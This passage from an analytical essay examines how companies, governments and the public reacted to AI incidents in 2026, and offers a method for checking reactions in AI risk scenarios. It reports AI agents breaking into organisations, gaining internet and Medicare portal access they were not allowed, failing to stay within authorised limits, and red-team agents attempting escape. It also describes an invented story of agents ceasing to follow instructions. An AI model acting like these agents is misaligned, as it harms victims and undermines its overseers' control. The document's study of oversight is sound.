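It is less clear what OpenAI was reacting to. It told Fortune (2026) that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On 7 August it had also said that Astra, its next flagship model, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help, and that it would slow the model's development. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. In its 18 August announcement, OpenAI gave both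 the break-in and Astra as reasons. Without the break-in, the pause might have been shorter or come later.

The new procedures would make a future reaction faster. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff should then stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, by contrast, the evaluation continued until people decided that it needed stopping. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly a fifth of what is used to run the models it watches, and it can't help with activity it fails to notice.

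OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August. Four days later, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough to release the model anyway, with the most dangerous abilities limited to selected testers, and began the rollout on 3 September.

On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access it wasn't supposed to have. This time OpenAI reacted at once and more widely, stopping training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

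OpenAI resumed training frontier models on 1 October. The pause had lasted eleven days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI let teams of agents try to escape and fixed the weaknesses they found. It did not announce the restart until 23 October. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had reported weaknesses from an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

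The lag fell from at least twelve days in July to almost nothing in September. That looks like the learning that Krakovna hoped smaller AI disasters would produce. It also looks like Britain's improvement between virus variants, because the September incident was similar to the July one. In the two pauses combined, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October, but it still released its most capable model in that period.

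### What rival developers did

Some rivals checked their own records. Nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Anthropic, which develops Claude, disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests going back to April. Meta reported a similar problem. Without the publicity about OpenAI, some of these incidents might have stayed secret for longer. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes a source who said the Hugging Face incident had begun a wider change in how the companies thought about safe development.

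Anthropic was at first less willing to slow down. In 2023 it had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to make it safe, but it dropped the promise about 29 months later, on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that it did so to avoid slowing development, and that under the new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The commitment to pause therefore no longer applies when Anthropic is under competitive pressure, which is when it would be most useful.

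On 14 August Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its new report. OpenAI announced a pause four days later. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as a reversal of roles, because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company, but added that neither company was stopping. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It slowed this work even though it had given up the rule that might have required it to.

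The clearest case of one rival matching another came on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In it he proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic promised to take the first of these steps unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company would do the same. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, posted "Dario is right" but made no commitment in the post.

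Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the main dissenter. On 15 September he implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security. In August, while part of OpenAI's work was on hold, Meta had released another model for anyone to download, and Zuckerberg had called for fewer American restrictions on such models. xAI released Grok 4.6 in the same week. Neither release proves that a rival sped up, because companies plan releases months ahead. Proving that would require knowing when each company had originally planned to release its model.

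The best evidence of speeding up is therefore Anthropic's policy change in February, because the company cited its competitors as a reason. The change came before the summer's incidents. Once those were public, developers promised more caution, and some delayed models. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety organisation Fathom told Axios that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check a model's alignment.

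### Governments write rules and take them back

On 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of very large models to report their training and safety tests to the government. The reporting threshold was 10²⁶ calculations, more than any model was known to have used at the time, so the rule was designed to apply to future models. Because Biden had acted without Congress, President Trump could revoke the order the same way, and he did so on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later he signed another order that aimed to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

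The European Union took longer to act, but its AI Act is harder to undo. The Act came into force in August 2024, and developers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since August 2025. On 2 August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT's release, the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Six days earlier, however, an amending law had postponed another part of the Act. Companies that use AI for "high-risk" purposes, such as choosing whom to hire, now have until December 2027 to comply instead of August 2026. For AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, the deadline moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Within a week, Europe had tightened its control over model developers and postponed rules for many uses of AI. Reporting only one of these decisions could make Europe look strict or negligent.

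American states have partly filled the gap that the federal government left. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report certain serious incidents within fifteen days of discovering them. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, but only from 2028.

At the federal level, the main reactions of 2026 were voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes an order from June that set up a voluntary system for the government to examine powerful models before release, apparently because of their growing ability to carry out cyberattacks. On 29 September, 70 days after OpenAI's public admission, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In a single page, they promised:

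1. internal controls to stop models from getting into systems they should not enter, among other dangers;
2. an internal team to check that those controls work;
3. an outside auditor to check them independently;
4. a committee of the board to review the audits and see that problems are fixed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. However, Robles' *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reported remarks in which the vice president preferred working with the companies to regulating them. On the same day, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence"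 instead of "artificial intelligence", which has no obvious effect on safety.

Audit quality is another weakness. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors and calls the gap a giant loophole. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter requirements, but her question is fair.

For two months the accord had no published timetable. On 3 December the companies agreed with the administration to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January as well. That two-month delay is fairly short for a government programme, but the deadlines are only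 for having auditors and standards, and it will take longer to find out whether either works.

Officials who already had legal powers could move faster. In late August, about five weeks after OpenAI's admission, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states asked it to preserve documents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that companies might use safety worries to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, but he and Trump say existing law will apply. These investigations are the closest federal and state governments have come to enforcement over the incidents.

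Members of Congress have proposed new powers. Representative Ted Lieu's office has published an article on his website about a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. Such a bill is only a statement until Congress passes it.

### The United States and China

A country that fears losing a race is likely to be wary of slowing down, so even a weak agreement between the United States and China would matter. In November 2024 Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The next steps came at a summit in September 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI safety and a dialogue that was to meet by November, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

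On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the United States and China had agreed to set up the channel, which each would use to alert the other to serious incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected them to compare how they test advanced models before release.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is broader than the 2024 agreement. But humans can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, and the report mentions no way to check compliance.

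Trump and Xi remained far apart on AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposed any global rules that might restrain AI, though Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reported that he conceded it had some bad elements that needed careful management. A few days earlier, his government had tightened its restrictions on China's access to the technology behind advanced AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough at the meeting.

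The restrictions are binding and could slow AI development in China, though they may also lead China to build its own chip industry faster. Their purpose is to keep an American lead, so a writer would be wrong to count them as a safety measure just because they could slow AI development.

### The Medicare portal

The incident at Hugging Face became public within days because the victim noticed it. Another case took much longer to reach the people who needed to know. On 18 June 2026 an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. The government was not told until 10 September. The delay was

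12 + 31 + 31 + 10 = 84 days,

counting the remaining days of June, then July, August and the first ten days of September.

Response lag is the time from an event to a reaction in force. It has four parts: somebody must detect the event, disclose it to those who can act, decide what to do and put the decision into effect. The 84 days cover only detection and disclosure. For the rest, the White House accord can serve as an example of a reaction, although it concerned the whole industry and the Medicare case was not necessarily a reason for it:

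| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and disclosure | 18 June to 10 September | 84 |
| Decision | 10 to 29 September | 19 |
| Implementation, to the first deadline | 29 September to 31 December | 93 |
| Total | 18 June to 31 December | 196 |

The decision was the shortest stage here, although ministers often get the blame for slow reactions. If the government had heard about the access after a week and the other stages had taken as long as they did, the total would have been 119 days. Halving the decision time would have saved only nine or ten days.

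The delay also left people less informed when they reacted to other events. During those 84 days OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company paused and restarted training, and Astra went on sale. Federal officials who followed these events did not know that an agent had been inside a government health system since before the July attack.

A legal deadline for reporting incidents would help, but perhaps less than it seems. California's fifteen days start when the developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring can take two months to discover one, report it two weeks later and still obey the law. A deadline that started when the incident happened would give companies a reason to look for incidents, though it would also punish them for missing ones they could not have detected.

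### Voters, protesters and staff

Opinion polls show widespread worry about AI, but the answers depend on the question. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and was 50% in 2025, after two more years of AI progress.

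The polls of autumn 2026 asked about speed, regulation and harm:

- "Too fast", "about right" or "too slow"? Of 2,140 American adults interviewed between 24 and 28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, and Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report the results.
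- Should the government do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves? Nearly seven in ten of 1,000 likely voters in the state of Georgia said it should, including 61% of Republicans, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026).
- Is AI good or bad for society? In a national poll from October, 57% said bad and 42% good. A third thought it carried a high risk of human extinction, and 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Yet half said that AI was good for them personally, as The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports.

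None of these questions is about what people would give up. Someone can say AI is developing too fast without being willing to pay more for electricity, lose a useful assistant or see China take the lead. Also, the alternative in the regulation question is self-regulation by companies, and few people would expect much from that.

Wei Dai was partly right to expect that AI risk would become a party-political issue. In the September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Yet about eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, wanted the government to make human control a high priority. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI, but his opponents hardly benefited, since 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle it well. Politicians therefore have reason to say they worry about AI, but less reason to think a particular policy will win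 them an election.

People react more strongly to what they can see nearby. In Georgia, 61% of likely voters opposed building more data centres for AI, mainly because of the local environment, neighbours' quality of life, and the use of water and electricity. Data centres had also become an issue in important races before the November elections. This opposition could slow AI by making computing power scarcer, even though many of the opponents aren't thinking about loss of control. Scenario writers who consider only marches against superintelligence would miss this kind of public resistance.

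Protests over AI have been small, and while they can attract reporters, they don't frighten governments. In September 2025 a protester went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices. A year later, a small group held up signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety, as a photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows.

Staff have more direct influence than protesters, because the companies can't easily replace them. By mid-August 2026, employees of the leading developers had signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Axios describes the companies as having signed it, but a letter from employees doesn't commit their employers to anything. OpenAI had also lost several senior people, including its head of safety systems, and Freedman thought more researchers would have left if the company had not paused. If he is right, the letter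 helped bring about OpenAI's voluntary pause, even though its signatories had no formal authority.

Other companies can apply pressure too. Three days after OpenAI's admission, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details of the attack. OpenAI promised a full technical report without giving a date, and published it on 26 August.

### Fast reactions and lasting ones

The table sorts some of the reactions by kind and by their probable effect.

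| Date | Reaction | Kind | Effect on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter asks for a six-month pause | Statement | None visible |
| March–April 2023 | Italy acts against ChatGPT | Enforced rule | Interrupted its use in one country for four weeks |
| October 2023 | American order requires reports on very large models | Binding rule, revoked in January 2025 | Probably slight |
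| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Voluntary measure, withdrawn | Removed a possible brake |
| July 2026 | EU postpones high-risk duties | Binding rule, delayed | Makes AI easier to deploy |
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training | Voluntary measure | Slowed it by weeks |
| August 2026 | EU gains powers over general-purpose models | Binding rule | May slow it, depending on enforcement |
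| August 2026 | Alabama sends OpenAI a subpoena | Investigation under existing law | None visible |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Voluntary measure | Slowed it by at least eleven days and delayed a product |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi agree on an incident channel | Statement, until the channel exists | None yet |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary measure | Probably slight |
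| November 2026 | United States tightens technology controls on China | Binding rule | Slows Chinese developers, at least at first |
| From 2028 | Illinois requires audits | Binding rule, not yet in effect | May slow it slightly |

Most of this is evidence against the claim that nobody reacts to AI. Although the attack on Hugging Face killed no one, it was followed within twelve weeks by pauses, a subpoena, several resignations, talks between the two leading powers and a ceremony at the White House. Some of these would probably have happened anyway. But Barnett thought in 2023 that further progress in AI would prompt further reactions, and he was right about that. It is too early to judge his forecast of sensible American rules on deception by 2035.

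The comparison with the invented blackout is less comforting, because the developer's behaviour in that story turns out to be realistic. The fictional developer publishes a report and releases a stronger model within two months of sixty deaths. OpenAI also published a report, and it began to release a stronger model 45 days after finding out what its agents had done. The story leaves out the prosecutors, the rivals checking their own systems, the staff who resigned and the weeks of safety work before the release.

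Those who expect society to handle AI face a different difficulty, because the quickest reactions were voluntary and a company can end a voluntary pause as quickly as it starts one. OpenAI could stop its models on the day of an incident, faster than any parliament could have acted, but it also decided by itself when to resume. Binding rules last longer, though Biden's order did not, and they tend to arrive years late unless governments use old laws in an emergency. Few AI policies so far have been both fast and hard to reverse. Governments could get closer by giving a regulator the power in advance to stop a dangerous training run, as public health laws let Britain act quickly against COVID-19.

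The number of reactions is also a poor measure of their success. OpenAI had strengthened its security at great cost after July and still had another incident in September. Catching that one quickly was an improvement, but it doesn't show that the company could contain a much more capable model.

The record contains only incidents that somebody noticed, and famous ones are overrepresented. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm and near-harm from AI, had more than 260 for 2026 by October, and most drew no reaction comparable to the one that followed the Hugging Face incident. Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, much of which might have stayed unknown if OpenAI hadn't carried out a review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people discover 30% of dangerous incidents in time and react seriously to 90% of those.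 A historian who studied the known incidents would conclude that people nearly always react, but the true rate would be 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%. Better monitoring could raise that rate far more than a more anxious public, which could raise it only to 30%.

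## How to check the reactions in a narrative

Missing reactions are easy to overlook, because a good storyteller has moved on to the next event before anyone wonders what the insurers did. The following procedure makes a reader go back and ask:

1. Establish whether the text is a warning, a conditional scenario or a forecast.
2. List the actors, including those the writer leaves out.
3. For each major event, ask what each actor sees, what it stands to lose, what it can do and what stops it.
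4. Mark unexplained inaction and unearned rescue.
5. Compare the response lag with the pace of events.
6. Change one reaction and see whether the ending survives.

In the invented blackout story, used here as an example, sixty people die in March 2029, power companies in eleven countries install a stronger model after its release in May, and in 2031 its successors stop following instructions.

### Step 1: What kind of claim is it?

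Only a forecast has to include everyone's likely reactions. A warning leaves them out on purpose, so it isn't a flaw if the governments in it do nothing. A conditional scenario may also assume inaction, but that assumption applies only to the actors and actions it names. For example, if a scenario assumes that no government restricts AI in power grids, victims' families can still sue and power companies can still cancel their contracts.

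Planners often write scenarios in sets, so the set needs checking as well as each scenario. *Polyscene* (2026) treats all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible but expects them to differ in structure rather than vary one base case. Planners may include a passive government in one of four scenarios to challenge ministers who are sure they would act. But if the government is passive in all four, the planners have assumed inaction, perhaps without noticing.

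Many writers don't say whether their scenario is a forecast or an illustration, and some say one thing in a preface and another in interviews. Probabilities and phrases like "most likely" suggest a forecast, but exact dates don't, since novelists use them too. If an author calls a story an illustration but later cites it as a reason to expect disaster by 2031, the later claim is the one to check. If it's still unclear, a reader can treat the text as a forecast and say so when reporting the result.

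### Step 2: Who is missing?

The writer may have forgotten the actors who matter most, so a reader needs to look beyond the characters in the story. For each event, the reader can ask who got hurt, who has to pay, who has legal power over the people responsible, and who could profit from the trouble. For the blackout, these questions turn up several actors who do nothing in the story: the victims' families, the power company's insurer, prosecutors, regulators in the eleven countries that buy the new model, and the developers of competing agents.

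Cairns and Wright, in *Making scenario interventions matter*, use four broader questions from the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg. The questions are where events are heading, whether that is desirable, what people should do about it, and who gains and who loses by which mechanisms of power. The last is the most useful here because people who lose have a motive to react, and those who gain have a motive to stop them.

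Gaps in the list may not be random. *A decision-analysis-based framework for analyzing stakeholder behaviour in scenario planning* (Cairns, Goodwin and Wright, 2015) cites research suggesting that managers who believe the interests of different groups conflict may overlook some of those groups because they can't cope with the complexity. Scenario writers probably do this too, in which case the missing actors will often be the ones who would have complicated the plot.

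Deciding how finely to divide an actor takes judgement, but a reasonable rule is to split it whenever its parts know or want different things. "The government" is too coarse if the energy ministry wants the agents and the interior ministry is afraid of them. Similarly, around 1970 a small group of planners at Shell wrote energy scenarios, one of which anticipated the tripling of oil prices that followed the 1973 war in the Middle East. According to *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2025), the company ignored the scenarios because too few of its top leaders had taken part. A writer who treated Shell as one actor would have to decide whether it anticipated the price rise, when some of its staff did and its leaders didn't.

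### Step 3: Four questions for each event

The idea behind this step comes from business planning. In his 1995 article in MIT Sloan Management Review, Schoemaker proposed three tests of a scenario's internal consistency. They concern its trends, its combinations of outcomes, and the reactions of major stakeholders, meaning people and organisations with an interest in what happens. *Future of work in 2050*, which applies scenarios to employment, summarises the tests as reasons to discard a scenario:

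- Its trends don't fit the same period.
- Its outcomes contradict each other. For example, people can't both switch to cashless payment and use cash machines more.
- It puts major players in unlikely positions.

An actor is unlikely to stay in a position that it dislikes and can change because, as Cairns, Goodwin and Wright write, powerful stakeholders whose interests are under threat "are unlikely to remain inactive". A scenario in which such an actor does nothing will probably turn into a different scenario.

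Cairns and colleagues turned this idea into a nine-stage method. The analyst writes the scenarios, scores how far each actor achieves its objectives in each one, and looks for actors who fall well short. For those actors, the analyst lists the available strategies and estimates how well each would work and whether the actor has the power to carry it out. They define power as the probability that an actor can implement a particular strategy in a particular scenario, so the same actor's power can vary between scenarios.

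Their example is the scrapping of old ships on the beaches of Bangladesh, which is cheap, dangerous and dirty. An invented shipping company gives profit a weight of 0.6 and less pollution a weight of 0.4. If nothing changes in the industry, it does best by running its ships until they wear out and then selling them to whoever will take them. But the analysts give it only a 7 in 10 chance of being able to follow this plan, because environmental campaigners could damage its reputation. They give the cleanest plan a 4 in 10 chance, because competitors that skip clean scrapping could undercut the company's prices. The workers who break up the ships would like safer conditions but need the wages more, and have no real alternative.

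A story in which these workers close the yards would therefore need much more explanation than one in which they keep working. The same distinction helps with AI scenarios. A frightened public is little obstacle to a developer if nobody in it can vote, sue, strike or stop buying.

The four questions in this step are a simpler version of that method, without the scores. Here are some answers for the blackout, with a few invented details that the original story lacks:

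| Actor | What it sees | What it stands to lose | What it can do | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Sixty deaths and the developer's report | The next election | Ban agents from switching controls | Too few engineers to replace them |
| Insurer | A very large claim | Money, if it happens again | Raise premiums or refuse to cover AI agents | Competitors who offer cheaper cover |
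| Victims' families | The deaths and, after the report, their cause | Compensation | Sue and talk to the press | A law that limits the company's liability |
| Rival developer | The technical details in the report | Customers who stop trusting any agent | Delay its own agent, or sell it as the safe one | Investors who want a quick release |
| Developer's staff | Internal logs that nobody else has | Jobs and shares | Resign or go to a regulator | Secrecy agreements |

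Actors can misinterpret what they see or hear. Schoemaker and Phadnis recount that on 7 December 1941, the captain of an American submarine returning to port heard muffled explosions from the shore and assumed they came from road building. He was hearing the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. A grid operator in 2029 might likewise blame a faulty sensor for the agent's first odd switching operations. A writer can use such a mistake to explain a delayed reaction, but the mistake stops being plausible soon after sixty people have died.

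An actor's statements can also mislead. Cairns and Wright warn that powerful people may support a change in public while working against it in private, and that they can shape events by failing to act. If a power company in the story welcomes a new safety law, a reader should check what its lobbyists ask for. Otherwise the reader may mistake the welcome for a reaction when the company has changed nothing.

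Cairns and Wright also acknowledge that there is no empirical evidence that the critical scenario method, which the nine-stage method extends, works in practice. The ship example uses invented organisations and the analysts' own estimates. Asking what each actor sees, wants and can do seems sensible, but there is little reason yet to think that it makes anyone a better forecaster.

### Step 4: Unexplained inaction and unearned rescue

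Unexplained inaction is a point where an actor sees a threat to its interests and has the means to act, but does nothing, with no reason given. The insurer in the blackout story is an example, because it has just paid an enormous claim and could raise its premiums next month, but doesn't. A voter on another continent who never heard of the blackout doesn't count, and neither does a widow who would like to sue but has signed away the right.

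Unearned rescue is the opposite fault, in which an actor reacts faster or better than its record supports, again with no reason given. Suppose the eleven countries sign a treaty in April 2029, send inspectors to every data centre in May and delete the last copy of the agent in June. Nothing in the record of climate or AI negotiations supports this. A regulator using an old law to suspend the new model about four months after its release, as Italy's did with ChatGPT, would be much less surprising.

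*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) gives another reason to be suspicious of sudden competence. It rates thirteen capabilities that a government might need in an AI crisis, including ways to contain a system and to verify what has happened. All but one are above what it calls the "improvisation line", which suggests that officials could not improvise them during a crisis. Scenarios in which people lose control of AI require as many as twelve at once. A writer who wants the government to resolve the crisis should therefore show it building some of these capabilities beforehand, and who pays for them.

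Readers should mark implausible rescues as well as implausible inaction, because looking only for inaction will push every story towards a happy ending, and looking only for rescues will push every story towards a bad one.

The marks also have to be considered together, because several plausible inactions can make an implausible story. If a plot needs six actors to do nothing, and each has a 70% chance of doing nothing independently of the others, the chance that all six do is

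0.7⁶ ≈ 12%.

This calculation changes when several actors fail to react for the same reason, so one strong reason usually helps a story more than six weak ones. If the power company successfully hides the agent's role from everyone, for example, the cover-up explains why the insurer, the families and the voters don't react, and the writer has to make only the cover-up believable.

A weak reason can also mislead the reader. Thinking up reasons often improves people's estimates of probability, but Schoemaker's notes to his 1995 article describe an exception from his own research. People who had to give reasons for extreme outcomes sometimes became more confident that the outcomes wouldn't happen, because they didn't believe the reasons. In the same way, a reader who finds the author's explanation of why parliament stays passive silly may overlook better ones.

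### Legitimate reasons for doing nothing

When a narrative doesn't explain why an actor fails to act, the writer can often supply the missing reason. Six reasons are common, and each needs its own evidence.

**Secrecy.** The writer should say who knows the secret, how many of them there are and why none of them talks. If 200 employees know what the agent did, and each has a 0.1% chance a month of telling a journalist or an official, the chance that the secret lasts a year is 0.999^(200 × 12), or about 9%. If only 20 people know, it is about 79%. These figures are rough because real employees influence each other, but a secret that a whole company keeps for three years needs more explanation than one a small team keeps for three months. The victims of an attack may also notice it, as Hugging Face did.

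The dates in a scenario show whether events move too fast for people to react. If the agent takes over the grid two days after its first odd behaviour, nobody will expect a new law, but readers might still expect an engineer to pull a switch. The writer should therefore deal with the quickest available reaction as well as the slowest.

A government may refuse to slow down because it expects a rival country to carry on. The story should show why it believes this, and why the two countries can't agree to slow down or can't check that the other is keeping its word. Rivalry doesn't explain careless security, because a country in a race has more reason than usual to stop spies from stealing its models. A story that includes both a fierce race and careless security should give another reason for the carelessness.

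**Capture** means that a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. A writer can make it plausible with officials who move to jobs at the developer, a local economy that depends on the developer's data centres, or earlier cases that the regulator dropped. Capture explains only the regulator's silence, so if the courts, insurers and foreign governments are also silent, the narrative needs to give reasons for that too.

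If a narrative uses disagreement to explain why nobody reacts to a danger, the writer should name the sides and say which of them can block what. Such disagreement usually leaves traces, such as failed bills, split votes and rival expert reports. In a country where a single minister can suspend the agent, disagreement in parliament does little to explain why the agent is still running.

**Dependence on the technology.** In a story, it may be impossible by 2031 to switch the agents off without cutting the power to hospitals. The story should then describe what would stop working, how long a replacement would take, and how people came to rely on the agents. Dependence explains why nobody turns the agents off, but not why nobody trained spare engineers in 2029, when there was still time.

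Some inaction is psychological. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe "willful blindness", in which people half-consciously suppress or distort an alarming signal to avoid facing something unwelcome. This does happen, but a writer could use it to excuse any character's inaction. To make it convincing, the writer needs a particular person with a particular motive, such as a chief executive who has promised investors the new model by May, and a reason why nobody around her objects.

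### Step 5: Response lag and the pace of events

An actor who reacts may still be too late. If a capability doubles every D days, then during a response lag of L days, from the event to a reaction in force, it grows by a factor of

2^(L/D).

The formula is the one that made a week's delay so costly in the pandemic, with AI capability in place of infections.

For D one can use the doubling time of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes with 50% success. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, but 89 days since 2024. Later estimates fall between the two. The UK AI Security Institute reported 4.2 months in May 2026 for a stricter version that requires 80% success, and Anthropic reported roughly four months in June. The following table uses 120 days to represent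 these later estimates.

Take a law that a governor signs on 6 July 2026 and whose duties begin on 1 January 2028. The gap is 544 days. The table also includes two lags from the AI incidents of 2026: the 12 days between the start of the main attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were responsible, and the 196 days from the Medicare incident to the first deadline under the White House accord. (METR's long-run doubling time is also 196 days, by coincidence.)

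| Lag | Growth if D = 196 days | Growth if D = 120 days | Growth if D = 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 1.04-fold | 1.07-fold | 1.10-fold |
| 196 days | 2-fold | 3.1-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 544 days | 7-fold | 23-fold | 69-fold |

If the best models could do 16-hour tasks when the governor signed, then by the time the duties began they could do tasks of about 110, 370 or 1,100 hours, depending on the doubling time. At 40 hours a week, those are jobs of roughly three, nine or 28 weeks. The choice of doubling time hardly matters for a short lag, but it is the most important input for a long one.

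The 544 days cover only the time after the decision. If detection, disclosure and decision took another 103 days, as they did between the Medicare incident and the accord, the total lag would be 647 days. Growth at D = 120 would then be 42-fold instead of 23-fold.

It can be more useful to solve the formula for the longest acceptable lag. Suppose a safety rule still works on systems up to four times as capable as those it was written for. Four-fold growth takes two doublings, so the lag can be at most 2D, which is 392, 240 or 178 days for the three doubling times. A law that takes 544 days fails in every case unless its drafters write it for the systems of 2028 rather than those of 2026.

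These numbers have several weaknesses. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the January doubling times may be a little too short. METR also calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the horizons of 110 hours and more are extrapolations far beyond what it can measure. The tasks are mainly in software and similar work. A model with a horizon 23 times as long isn't 23 times as dangerous, and it may be no better at persuading a minister or running a power grid. The trend also may not last another 544 days.

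The lag can also exaggerate the problem, because companies may start to comply before a law's duties begin, and a rule can target future models, as Biden's order did. Governments can also make some decisions early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends concrete triggers that people can observe, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own or doing more than half of AI research. A government that had already agreed how to respond to a trigger would spend less time arguing afterwards, but it would save little of the 544 days unless it had also hired the auditors.

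A reader checking a story needs to know whether D comes from the world or from the text. A test of internal consistency uses the story's own pace. If its agents double in ability every 60 days, a law that takes 544 days will arrive when they are more than 500 times as capable as they were at the start, and the writer is right to make the law useless. To test the story as a forecast, the reader should also ask whether anything in the record supports 60 days. A writer who speeds up the AI and leaves everything else at its present pace has made inaction likely by assumption.

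Even when a full response would take a long time, a narrative that shows no reaction at all is unrealistic. In the blackout story, about 24 months pass between the deaths and the loss of control. A law might come too late to help, but the committee hearings, emergency orders and lawsuits that precede it would come in time.

### Step 6: Changing one reaction

In the last step, the reader tests which marks matter by changing one reaction, keeping the rest of the story the same as far as possible, and working through the consequences to the end. Cairns and colleagues finish with a similar step, a sensitivity analysis in which the analyst varies the scores, weights and power ratings to see whether the conclusions change.

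Suppose a reader thinks the blackout story, taken as written, has a 40% chance of ending in a loss of control. These invented estimates show what single changes might do:

- If insurers double their premiums, the chance falls to 38%, because power companies pass on the cost.
- If the developer delays its May release until December, it falls to 35%.
- If all eleven countries require a person to approve each switching operation, it falls to 10%.

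The insurer's silence is a small fault in the story. The countries' failure to pass the law is much more serious, and an author who offers the story as a forecast should spend most of the available space explaining it.

Other actors will respond to the new reaction, so a reader should follow its effects past the first one. The power companies might obey the approval law by giving one tired operator 400 requests an hour, and he might approve them all, in which case the ending would stay the same. A reader should also try reactions that make things worse. A defence ministry impressed by the blackout might pay the developer to build a stronger agent, and the loss of control might come in 2030.

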